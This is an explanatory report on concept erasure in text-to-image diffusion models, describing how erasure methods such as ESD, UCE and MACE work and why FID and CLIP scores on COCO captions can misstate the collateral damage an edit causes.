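# Measuring what an image generator can still do after a concept has been erased

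## What erasure changes in an image generator, and what has to be preserved

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Concept erasure edits such a model so that it stops producing one chosen thing: an object, an artist's style, a particular person's face, or a kind of content such as nudity. Erasure is needed because these models train on captioned images scraped from the web and so learn copyrighted styles and explicit material. Retraining on cleaned data is possible but very expensive, so since 2023 researchers have published dozens of ways to edit the finished model instead.

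The *target concept* is what the editor wants to remove. The *original model* is the generator before the edit, and the *erased model* is the generator after it. *Collateral damage* is any loss of ability on content that nobody meant to remove. Understanding where this damage comes from requires a rough picture of how the generator works and which part of it an edit changes.

### From prompt to picture

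Most erasure research uses latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models, follows it. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers called a latent, and another, the decoder, turns a latent back into an image. The generating itself happens among the latents. During training, the procedure adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real image, and a third network, the U-Net, learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the caption $c$, by minimizing

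$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise, the program removes some of the predicted noise, and the cycle repeats, often for several dozen steps. The decoder then turns the clean latent into a picture. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same model, prompt, seed and settings give the same picture every time. If an original and an erased model are run with the same prompt, seed and settings, any difference between their pictures is therefore due to the erasure.

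The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Inside the U-Net, layers called cross-attention combine the embeddings with the unfinished image:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad K = W_K c, \quad V = W_V c.$$

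The queries $Q$ come from regions of the image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text. Each region compares its query with every token's key and draws most heavily on the values of the tokens that match best. Roughly, keys determine where in the image a word acts, and values determine what it contributes there.

One more step strengthens the prompt's hold. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with a prompt and with an empty one. At each step the generator takes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

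$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

### Where the methods intervene

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) sort concept erasure methods into those that fine-tune the model (continue training it), those that compute new weights directly, and those that leave the weights unchanged and intervene during generation.

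The best-known fine-tuning method is ESD, introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). It trains the U-Net until its prediction for the target's name matches the guidance formula with the sign reversed, $\epsilon(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$, so that naming the concept pushes the image away from it. UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), needs no training. It solves an equation for new matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ that process the target's name as if it were a substitute, such as "art" for a painter, while preserving a list of other concepts.

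Other methods add small modules. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPM, which attaches a very thin correction to layers of the network and adjusts its strength according to how closely the prompt resembles the target. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a direct rewrite of cross-attention with one trained add-on per concept, and merges the add-ons for as many as 100 concepts. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) inserts an eraser after each cross-attention layer and penalizes it for acting outside the image regions that respond to the target's name. Together, the erasers amount to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters.

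Users can often bring an erased concept back with oddly worded prompts, and adversarially trained variants of erasure methods are meant to prevent this. AdvUnlearn, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternates between searching for such prompts and training the text encoder to resist them. STEREO withstands an attack that defeats several rival methods, but *SuMa* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that this robustness comes with lower image quality.

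At generation time, SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) finds the tokens that pull a prompt toward a set of unwanted keywords and projects their embeddings away from that set before they reach the U-Net. SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the U-Net's internal activity into many separately adjustable features. It suppresses the features tied to the target while the model runs, which adds about 10% more computation.

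### Why an edit reaches other content

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ handle every word of every prompt. No block of them belongs to Van Gogh. UCE makes the consequence easy to calculate, because its solution is an explicit formula. Take one target embedding $c_1$ with substitute $c_*$, and subtract the old matrix from the new one. The output for any other embedding $c$ then moves by

$$(W - W^{\text{old}})\,c = W^{\text{old}}(c_* - c_1)\,\bigl(c_1^T M^{-1} c\bigr),$$

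where $M$ is the sum of $cc^T$ over all the edited and preserved embeddings. So every other word shifts along the same line as the target, by an amount that depends on its overlap with the target. The preserved concepts enlarge $M$ in the directions they cover and damp the overlap there. A related word that nobody put on the list gets whatever protection happens to spill over. Gandikota and colleagues give an example from UCE's predecessor, a method called TIME: editing "doctor" so that the model draws women might also change who appears as a teacher.

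The embeddings are entangled before they reach these matrices, since each one absorbs information from other words in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. An eraser that targets only the concept's name will therefore miss some of the concept, and one that also targets the surrounding words risks harming what those words describe.

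Concepts also share denoising steps. Lu and colleagues explain that in the early steps, portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley are both just a vague outline of a face, and the identity forms later. Changing the early predictions to remove one Paul may also remove the other, so MACE concentrates its training on the later steps.

How far the damage spreads also depends on which weights the editor changes. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to remove Van Gogh's style by tuning only the cross-attention layers, other painters' styles barely changed. Tuning the remaining layers instead removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. They still recommend the broader version for nudity, because nudity often appears in images whose prompts never mention it. Removing a concept that users can reach without naming it therefore involves some damage to other concepts.

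Yoon and colleagues found that filtering prompts too bluntly can degrade a model's images even when its weights are unedited, apparently because the filtered prompts no longer resemble those it was trained on.

### The losses to look for

Asking for the target and counting how often it appears is the obvious test of an eraser, but proves very little on its own. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model which returned only black images would get a perfect removal score and be useless. So would a model that answered every prompt with the same harmless landscape. Papers on erasure therefore set a second requirement, under names such as "specificity" (MACE) and "locality" (Receler). Both terms cover several kinds of failure.

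The crudest kind of damage is a general loss of quality, where pictures get worse whatever the prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that some versions of Stable Diffusion edited to remove nudity defaulted to repetitive backgrounds, such as brick walls, when prompted for ordinary objects. In milder cases, pictures are blurry or show broken anatomy. Adversarial training seems especially likely to cause this loss of quality. When Zhang and colleagues added it to ESD with nothing to protect ordinary images, FID rose from 16.7 for the original model to 26.48. FID is a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, and lower is better.

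Other damage affects concepts close to the target. A *neighbor concept* resembles or relates to the target but should survive the erasure, as donkey should when the editor erases horse. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with ESD, the generator's images of Mickey Mouse became severely distorted. They also tested "legislator", which they picked at random. It serves as a *control concept*, because if images of legislators degrade as badly as images of Mickey, the damage is not specific to cartoon characters.

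Some prompts name the target along with something harmless. Kim and Qi use the example of cypresses by Van Gogh. After a good erasure, the model should still paint cypresses, but not in Van Gogh's style. If it paints a portrait or an empty field instead, it has lost the harmless part of the request as well as the style. A test that only checks whether the result looks like a Van Gogh will count this as a success.

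Erasure can also damage composition, the ability to give each object its own attributes, number and place, even when the model can still draw each object alone. Komaei Koma and colleagues gave models with nudity removed an unrelated prompt, "a green banana and a brown dog". Several models left out one of the two objects or put a color on the wrong one. Tests that ask for a banana or a dog alone would probably miss these failures. The researchers attribute them to the model spreading its concepts across shared directions in cross-attention, so that an edit aimed at one concept disturbs the structure that ties colors to objects. The pictures are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

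Finally, an image can change without getting worse. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 50 artists with UCE, images made from the same prompt and seed had begun to differ visibly from the original model's. Yet the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 31.22, compared with 31.32 for the original. Most users lose nothing if they get a different but equally good picture of a dog. Lyu and colleagues call such changes "generation alteration" and consider them undesirable for anyone running a service. They report that, as the number of targets grows, these changes escalate into "concept erosion", in which the model forgets other concepts. If that is right, harmless changes deserve some attention as an early warning. But an evaluator who counts every changed pixel as damage will overstate the harm done by erasure, perhaps by a lot.

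### Damage compared with what

Whether a change counts as a loss depends on which model is used as the standard, usually the original. Lu and colleagues define specificity to mean that, on prompts unrelated to the target, the erased model's *distribution* of outputs should stay close to the original's, which allows individual pictures to differ. The training objective for SPM is stricter because it is meant to keep the noise predictions themselves unchanged, which amounts to keeping the picture the same. The original is an excellent practical standard because it already exists and anyone who has its weights can run it on the same prompts and seeds.

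Comparing an erased model with the original, however, treats everything the original could do as worth keeping, including abilities that depended on the target concept. The alternative is to compare it with a *retrained reference model*, trained on the same data minus the target. This approach comes from machine unlearning, a field that tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples. Suppose a model learned part of what it knows about hooves and manes from pictures of horses. Without those pictures, it might draw donkeys slightly worse. Slightly worse donkeys after erasing horses would then be what perfect removal implies, but a comparison with the original would count them as damage.

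Such a model is hard to obtain. The ESD paper by Gandikota and colleagues does not aim for this standard, arguing that a concept like nudity comes from a large and unknown part of the training data, so nobody can say precisely which images to leave out. Training also takes a prohibitive amount of compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of its training data, took 150,000 GPU-hours. It still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a set of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4, and some users complained that its ordinary pictures had got worse.

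Most published tests of erasure use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022. A shared base makes methods easier to compare, and Komaei Koma and colleagues still used 1.4 for all their tests in 2026. Fewer tests cover SDXL, a larger successor from 2023, or FLUX, a newer family that replaces the U-Net with a transformer. Lyu and colleagues put their SDXL results in an appendix, and Yoon and colleagues ran SAFREE on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Some methods do not work on other kinds of generator. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE relies on diffusion's denoising schedule and so does not apply to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece.

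## Computing the standard numbers: FID and CLIP score on COCO captions

Papers on concept erasure usually report Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and CLIP score as evidence that an edited model still works. The prompts usually come from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with short, human-written captions.

Erasure researchers took both measures from earlier work. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues proposed FID in 2017 for an older kind of image generator, and Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues proposed the CLIP score in 2021 for judging machine-written captions. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a 2022 method that steers generation away from unsafe content without changing any weights, already had published FIDs on COCO. When Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD the following year, they copied SLD's figures into their results table, which made sense only if they tested ESD the same way.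 Later researchers had the same reason to keep the convention. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), who introduce a newer erasure method in *TILDE*, say they report the CLIP score partly because essentially every rival method has one. In 2025, Kim and Qi already listed FID, the CLIP score and COCO captions as the common checks on what an erased model retains.

Two papers can compute "FID on COCO" in quite different ways, so these numbers often can't be compared across papers, even though such comparison is their main attraction.

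### From captions to an FID

The evaluator usually draws 10,000 or 30,000 captions from COCO's validation set and has each model generate one image per caption. Guidance requires two U-Net predictions per step, so generating 30,000 images at 50 steps each takes three million predictions per model. This is probably why many papers use only 10,000 captions.

Next, the evaluator resizes every image to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. FID uses the 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network computes just before choosing a category. The features depend on the textures, shapes and objects in the image. Each image is then a point in 2,048-dimensional space, and each set of images is a cloud of points.

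FID describes each cloud by its mean and covariance, and compares the two descriptions:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average feature vector of the images under test, and $\mu_2$ is that of the *reference set*, the images we compare them with. The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies within a set and which features vary together. The exponent ½ stands for a matrix square root, a matrix that gives $\Sigma_1\Sigma_2$ when multiplied by itself. $\text{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. An FID of zero means the two sets have the same feature mean and covariance, though they can still differ in other ways.

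With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and it becomes easy to work an example by hand. Suppose each set has just two images:

- The real photographs have feature values 6 and 14, so their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 4.
- The original model's images have values 9 and 15, so their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 3.
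- The erased model's images have values 9 and 13, so their mean is 11 and their standard deviation is 2.

The original model's FID against the photographs is $(12-10)^2 + (3-4)^2 = 5$, and the erased model's is $(11-10)^2 + (2-4)^2 = 5$. The edit moved the average closer to the photographs but made the images less varied, and the two effects cancelled. The FID between the erased model and the original model is $(11-12)^2 + (2-3)^2 = 2$, so this comparison does show the change.

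FID also doesn't depend on the captions. If every image from the erased model were paired with the wrong caption, the FID would stay the same, so evaluators need the CLIP score as well.

### Choices that move the FID

**Sample size.** FID comes out too high in small samples. Suppose an evaluator draws two sets of $n$ images from the same model. The true distance is zero, but the sample means and standard deviations will differ slightly by chance. FID squares these differences, so they can't average out to zero. For a single normally distributed feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected FID is about $3\sigma^2/n$. The problem is much worse in the real calculation, which uses 2,048 features, because the evaluator has to estimate about 2.1 million distinct covariance entries from 10,000 or 30,000 images.

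The excess distorts comparisons between models because it grows with $\sigma^2$, so a model with more varied images gets a larger penalty. If erasing a concept makes a model's images less varied, it also lowers this penalty, which hides a little of the loss. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so an evaluator can compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. At the very least, both models need the same number of images, because an FID from 10,000 images is not comparable to one from 30,000.

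Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces 512 × 512 pixel images, which the evaluator has to shrink before computing FID. Some software averages neighboring pixels first, while other software keeps some pixels and skips the rest, leaving jagged edges that affect Inception's features. COCO photographs come in various shapes, so the evaluator also has to decide whether to crop or squash them, and they carry traces of JPEG compression that freshly generated images lack. All of these differences can change the score, even though they are unrelated to erasure.

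**Guidance and steps.** Stronger guidance makes images closer to their prompts but less varied, so it tends to raise the CLIP score and, beyond a modest level, worsen the FID. Too few denoising steps leave images unfinished. Gandikota and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), which compares thirteen erasure methods, used the same scale and ran 50 steps per image.

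Guidance can also amplify the damage from an edit. It multiplies the prompt's effect by the scale $\alpha$, so if an edit shifts the prediction with the prompt by $\delta$ and doesn't change the prediction without the prompt, the guided prediction shifts by $\alpha\delta$, or $7.5\delta$ at a scale of 7.5. A test at low guidance could easily make an edit look less damaging than users will find it.

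**Seed.** *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that FID for Stable Diffusion 2.0 ranged from 21.60 to 31.97 when only the seed changed. That is a spread of about 10 points, while the stronger of two ESD edits that Gandikota and colleagues tested raised FID by less than 3.

Small samples don't explain the differences in FID between seeds. Each FID was computed from 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real COCO photographs, and the ranking of seeds largely held up on another 10,000 prompts. A few seeds tend to produce grayscale images whatever the prompt, and others put borders around the picture.

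But the figures are for the best and worst of 1,024 seeds, and the experiment reused one seed for all 10,000 images in a set. Every image in a set therefore started from the same noise and shared that seed's effects. Drawing new noise for each caption averages over the effects of many noise samples, so I expect the FID to vary far less from run to run.

The safest design gives every caption its own seed and uses the same list of seeds for both models. Someone could easily make a model look better by choosing its seeds. In the study, restricting generation to 65 well-performing seeds improved the same model's FID on new prompts.

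Together, these choices can make a large difference to FID. The SLD paper reported FIDs of 16.90 for its medium setting and 18.76 for its maximum setting. Gandikota and colleagues reran SLD and got 18.71 and 25.29. Their results table uses the published figures and puts their own in a footnote, which doesn't explain the gap. The stronger ESD edit scored 17.27, which is worse than medium SLD's published figure but better than its rerun figure. Even unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.50 in the ESD paper and 16.7 in the AdvUnlearn paper. An erased model's FID is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's FID from the same pipeline.

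### Photographs or the original model as the reference

The largest difference between published FIDs comes from the reference set. FID can be computed against real photographs, to measure how closely the outputs resemble COCO, or against the original model's outputs, to measure how much the edit changed them. Both versions are called "FID", and Kim and Qi's description of the measure as quantifying changes in perceptual quality fits either.

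The ESD paper gives an example of the first kind. The original model scored 14.50, which is far too high for a comparison with its own outputs, so the reference images must have been photographs. After a mild edit to remove nudity, the model scored 13.68, which is better than the original. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that COCO is a curated dataset without nudity, so a model that avoids nudity resembles it more. They may be right, but the improvement is only 0.82 points and is reported without an error margin. Whatever the cause, an edit can improve the score against photographs by making the model's pictures more like COCO, even if it doesn't preserve what the model could do.

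George and colleagues gave the erased and original models the same prompts and measured the FID between the two sets of outputs. Averaged over several artistic styles, the FID was 10.0 for ESD (the version that leaves cross-attention unchanged), 14.8 for UCE and 9.6 for their own method, TILDE. MACE scored 181.1 and could draw almost nothing after a style edit. It still worked well after object edits, so something may have gone wrong in the style runs.

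These figures can't be compared with the older ones because they use different reference images. The 14.50 that the ESD paper reports for unedited Stable Diffusion is the FID between that model's images and real photographs. UCE's 14.8 is almost the same number, but it measures the distance between the edited model's images and the original model's. The two papers also erased different targets from slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion.

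The two kinds of FID also have different baselines. An edit that changed nothing would get the original model's score against photographs. Against the original model's images, it would score zero if the evaluator used the same seeds, since the images would be identical, and somewhat above zero with different seeds because of the small-sample excess. An evaluator can measure the baseline for different seeds by generating two batches from the original model and computing the FID between them.

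An edit that changes nothing therefore gets a perfect score when the original model is the reference. In tests by George and colleagues, a method called EDiff had the lowest FID, 6.8, but removed the target style only 32% of the time. A low FID of this kind counts in a method's favor only if the method has also removed the target.

George and colleagues also tried to approximate a third reference, a model trained without the target. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a collection of stylized images with one style left out, then compared each erased model with the result using FADE, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to images (lower is better). EDiff scored 287 and UCE 138, which reverses their order on FID, but some of the reversal may come from the change of formula rather than the change of reference. The reference models are also flawed, because Stable Diffusion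 1.5 could already imitate Van Gogh before the fine-tuning, and leaving him out of the later images doesn't make the model forget him.

The original model's images are a better reference than photographs for finding out what an edit changed. They pass through the same resizing and compression as the erased model's images, and the cancellation in the worked example can't occur. Photographs are still useful for judging whether a change made the images less realistic. With either reference, FID may not respond to the kinds of damage erasure causes.

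### Scoring the match with the prompt

CLIP contains one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Its training pushed matching images and captions toward the same direction and mismatched ones apart. For an image $x$ with caption $c$, the score is

$$s(x, c) = 100 \cdot \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}\right),$$

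where $v$ is the image's embedding and $t$ is the caption's. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The evaluator then averages over all $N$ pairs:

$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i, c_i).$$

The CLIP score needs no reference set. The multiplier applied to the cosine is a matter of preference. Hessel and colleagues used 2.5, and some papers leave the cosine unscaled. The choice of CLIP model matters more, since CLIP comes in several sizes that produce different scores for the same image.

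An unedited Stable Diffusion model typically scores a little over 30 on the 100-point scale. The UCE paper reports 31.32 for the original model on COCO, and George and colleagues report 32.6 on their own prompts. The ESD paper reports 0.1592, or only 15.92 after multiplying by 100. The difference is probably due to a different CLIP version or scaling method, so readers can't compare the raw scores.

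CLIP scores fall well short of 100 even for a perfect match and stay well above zero for a hopeless one. Tests by George and colleagues show how much of the scale is used in practice. They gave every erased model the same prompts, which were unrelated to its target. A vision-language model then judged whether each image showed what the prompt asked for, and CLIP scored the same images.

| Method and erased target | Images showing the requested content | CLIP score |
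|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation, apple | 90% | 32.8 |
| ESD, apple | 78% | 31.7 |
| EraseFlow, dog | 68% | 30.4 |
| Scissorhands, apple | 53% | 27.8 |
| Scissorhands, cat | 16% | 22.8 |
| MACE, Van Gogh | 0% | 20.7 |

A model that gets nothing right still has a CLIP score of about 20, which is about 12 points below a healthy model. From the first row to the second, the share of correct images falls by 12 percentage points, while the CLIP score falls by only 1.1.

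The differences papers report are often much smaller than that. Erasing 50 artists with UCE worsened the score by only 0.1 points. In the ESD paper, the original model and all four edited or steered versions score between 0.1583 and 0.1594, and Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the edits had minimal effect on how well images match their prompts.

A tiny change in the average CLIP score can hide severe failures on a few captions. A drop of 0.1 could mean that every image got imperceptibly worse, or that one caption in a hundred lost 10 points, which is close to total failure on the scale above. Listing the captions whose scores fell most would distinguish the two cases. The problem is worse with COCO because its everyday captions seldom mention the concepts closest to the target, where failures are most likely.

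A statistical test doesn't help much in deciding whether a drop in CLIP score matters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the average over 30,000 images has a standard error of less than 0.02. A drop of 0.1 would then be easy to distinguish from chance, whether or not it mattered.

A higher CLIP score doesn't always mean that an image matches its caption better. In the ESD paper, real COCO photographs with their human-written captions scored 0.1561, lower than every set of generated images. The gap between the photographs and the original model is almost three times the full range of scores among the generated sets. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with CLIP's own text encoder, and guidance then amplifies the prompt's effect, so its images may score unusually high.

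CLIP is also poor at checking how the words in a caption fit together. Wang and colleagues, citing work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, note that text encoders often treat a prompt as an unordered "bag of words". This makes sense because CLIP was trained to match each image with the right caption among many others. Those captions usually mentioned different things, so the words alone were normally enough to identify the right one.

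For the earlier prompt with a green banana and a brown dog, CLIP may score a picture of a brown banana and a green dog nearly as high as a correct one, because both contain the same objects and colors. The same goes for a cup under a table instead of on it. An edit could seriously harm a model's ability to match colors to objects or place objects correctly while leaving the CLIP score almost unchanged.

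The CLIP model used for scoring should be independent of the erasure. Some methods, such as AdvUnlearn, retrain the generator's text encoder, and scoring images with that altered encoder would make the results unreliable. George and colleagues trained TILDE to avoid images that a particular CLIP model associates with the target, then used the same model to score the results. They argue that this keeps training and evaluation in the same embedding space, but it also means that any mistake the model makes about an image can affect both the edit and the test of the edit. Scoring the images again with a different model would be an easy way to check for this.

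## Testing whether FID registers the damage

If FID barely changes after an edit, the edit may have done little harm, or FID may not respond to the kind of harm the edit did. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. Simple arithmetic shows how small a change to expect when only a few images go wrong, and experiments, mostly on unedited generators, show which visual changes affect the score.

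### How a few ruined images disappear into the average

Suppose an edit ruins a fraction $p$ of a model's images and leaves the rest exactly as they were. Each ruined image moves by the same vector $d$ in feature space. The mean of the whole set then moves by only $pd$. If the reference set is the original model's outputs, the mean term of FID is

$$\lVert pd \rVert^2 = p^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

FID's mean term is the squared distance between the average feature vectors of two image sets. Ruining 1% of the generated images shifts their average feature vector one hundredth as far as ruining all of them would, so the mean term is one ten-thousandth as large.

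The ruined images also make the set more varied, which adds to the covariance term. With a single feature whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the total is

$$\text{FID} = p^2d^2 + \left(\sqrt{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,d^2} - \sigma\right)^2.$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 3$, the shift moves an average image beyond more than 99% of the undamaged ones.

| Share of images ruined | Mean term | Spread term | FID |
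|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0028 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.64 | 2.89 |
| 100% | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Ruining every image raises FID over 3,000 times as much as ruining one in a hundred.

If the evaluator uses the same seeds for both models and the unaffected images are identical, even an FID of 0.0028 is a genuine signal. But real edits usually change the other images slightly too, and different seeds add sampling noise. With 2,048 independent features of standard deviation 1 and 10,000 images per set, chance differences between the two sets' means add about 0.4 to FID on their own, which is well over 100 times the signal.

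This calculation is original to this report and uses a deliberately simple model. Real features are correlated, and ruined images don't all move in the same direction in feature space. If their directions vary, the mean moves even less.

FID is more sensitive to damage than the example suggests when the damage moves images in a direction where undamaged images hardly vary. If their standard deviation in that direction is 0.1 instead of 1, ruining 1% of the images gives an FID of 0.047, about 17 times the earlier value. If undamaged images don't vary at all in that direction, the formula reduces to $pd^2$, which is proportional to the number of ruined images.

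FID should therefore respond most to damage that looks unlike anything the original model produces, such as a strange artifact, and least to an ordinary picture of the wrong thing. For example, a model that has lost donkeys may instead draw a good picture of a cow.

### Why damage can improve the score against photographs

When the reference set is real photographs, the original model's mean already differs from theirs by some vector $m$. After the edit, the mean term is

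$$\lVert m + pd\rVert^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2 + 2p\,(m\cdot d) + p^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The cross term is proportional to $p$ instead of $p^2$, so it dominates when few images are ruined. It is positive if the ruined images move away from the photographs and negative if they move toward them.

Suppose the original model's mean is 1 above the photographs' mean and both standard deviations are 1, so FID is 1. If the edit ruins 1% of the images by moving them 3 units, FID rises to 1.063 when they move up but falls to 0.943 when they move down, even though the damage is equally large.

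With photographs as the reference, the same damage therefore changes FID about 20 times as much as it did in the first table, but FID can rise or fall. George and colleagues instead used the original model's outputs as the reference, which removes the cross term and leaves only the much smaller change in FID.

### Which visual changes move the score

All of this assumes that ruining an image changes its Inception features. Those features are only one layer away from the scores for Inception's 1,000 categories, which come from ImageNet, a labeled collection of photographs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how strongly FID depends on these categories in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*.

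"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" measured which parts of a generated image most affect FID by adding the image to the feature statistics of 49,999 others. ImageNet has no category for people or faces. In generated portraits, the most influential regions were usually outside the face, in places where Inception had detected something like a seat belt or a bow tie.

The researchers then tried to lower FID without changing the generator. They drew 50,000 images from a set of 250,000, using weights chosen to bring the feature statistics as close as possible to those of real photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for portraits and from 12.96 to 3.59 for places, the latter a drop of 72%. Sample grids showed no clear difference, although an improvement that large should be obvious. When the researchers recomputed the distance with CLIP features, it fell by only 4% for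 portraits and 11% for places. Matching the few highest-scoring categories for each image alone produced much of the drop in FID.

Erasure could change FID in the same way. After an edit to remove nudity, a model might draw fewer people and more furniture, and the score would depend partly on how much furniture the reference photographs contain. But if erasing one actor distorts other actors' faces, Inception's features may not change much, because the network wasn't trained to recognize faces.

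FID does change somewhat when it is computed only on images of a neighboring concept. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman and colleagues (2026) erased Bruce Lee and computed FID only on images of Tom Cruise, which avoids dilution because every image shows the neighbor concept. FID was 6.53 with the setting they adopted and 11.72 with another method, AdaVD. Two other settings had even lower FIDs, 4.09 and 4.42, but they seem to have left much of Bruce Lee in place, because his score was about 30 instead of 17 (lower means better erased). The trial used only 15 prompt templates, so a difference of a point or two may not mean much.

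FID can also improve when images get visibly worse. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) converted images from Muse, a text-to-image generator, into grids of codes. They replaced 20% of the codes at random and converted the grids back into images. FID against COCO photographs improved from 21.40 to 18.02. They report the same pattern for Stable Diffusion.

The cross term could explain that result, since the reference images were photographs. It doesn't explain another of their tests, in which they distorted COCO photographs and measured FID against the clean versions. FID again fell over the first few levels of distortion. So FID doesn't always rise as the damage worsens, even when the reference set is the undamaged version of the same images.

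Jayasumana and colleagues also compared FID with human judgment. They stopped Muse's refinement process early to produce worse pictures, then showed raters 1,633 pairs. Raters preferred the fully refined picture in 92.5% of them, but the unfinished pictures had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 compared with 21.40.

Shapes seem to be a particular weakness of FID. Google's Imagen 3 Team compared three generators on 30,000 COCO captions and concluded that FID rewards natural colors and textures but fails to detect distorted shapes and parts of objects (*Imagen 3*, 2024). If so, an edit could leave a model drawing malformed hands or five-legged horses without changing its FID much. The team based this conclusion on close inspection of the images, not a controlled test, and it had a reason to find fault with FID, since its own model scored worse than SDXL (17.2 versus 13.2). Human raters did prefer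 Imagen 3, though, and the team attributes the worse FID partly to the model's deliberately vivid colors.

FID captures even texture only partly. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) suppressed the fine detail in images and found that Inception's features changed very little. The features of CLIP and DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, were similarly insensitive. They were introducing their own texture metric, but the finding makes sense, because a network that learns to recognize dogs has to ignore whether the fur is slightly too smooth.

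### Better pictures with a worse FID

COCO itself is part of the problem. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models erasure researchers usually edit, and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. They used six reference sets. FFHQ and CelebA-HQ contain only faces, while COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet cover many subjects. MJHQ-30K contains images generated by Midjourney.

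For each reference image, they generated one picture from a matching prompt and kept the seed fixed as they varied the number of steps. They scored the results with FID and with ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

More steps generally improved ImageReward. FID also improved on the two face sets, but it got worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet as the pictures got better, and it stayed roughly level on MJHQ-30K.

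To explain this, Lee and Pak measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real images, so it reflects how realistic individual images are. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones, so it reflects how much of the real variety the model covers. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in FID that each measure accounted for.

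| Reference set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.676 | 0.833 |
| Flickr30K | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| MJHQ-30K | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| FFHQ | 0.989 | 0.672 |

On COCO, FID follows recall more closely than precision, so it can get worse when a model's pictures become less varied, even if each one looks better. An edit that made pictures slightly worse but more varied could improve FID.

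The COCO result alone is fairly weak. Each $R^2$ comes from only eight step counts, and the two COCO values add up to more than 1, so precision and recall must have changed together to some extent. Flickr30K, which also contains everyday photographs with human-written captions, shows a much clearer difference.

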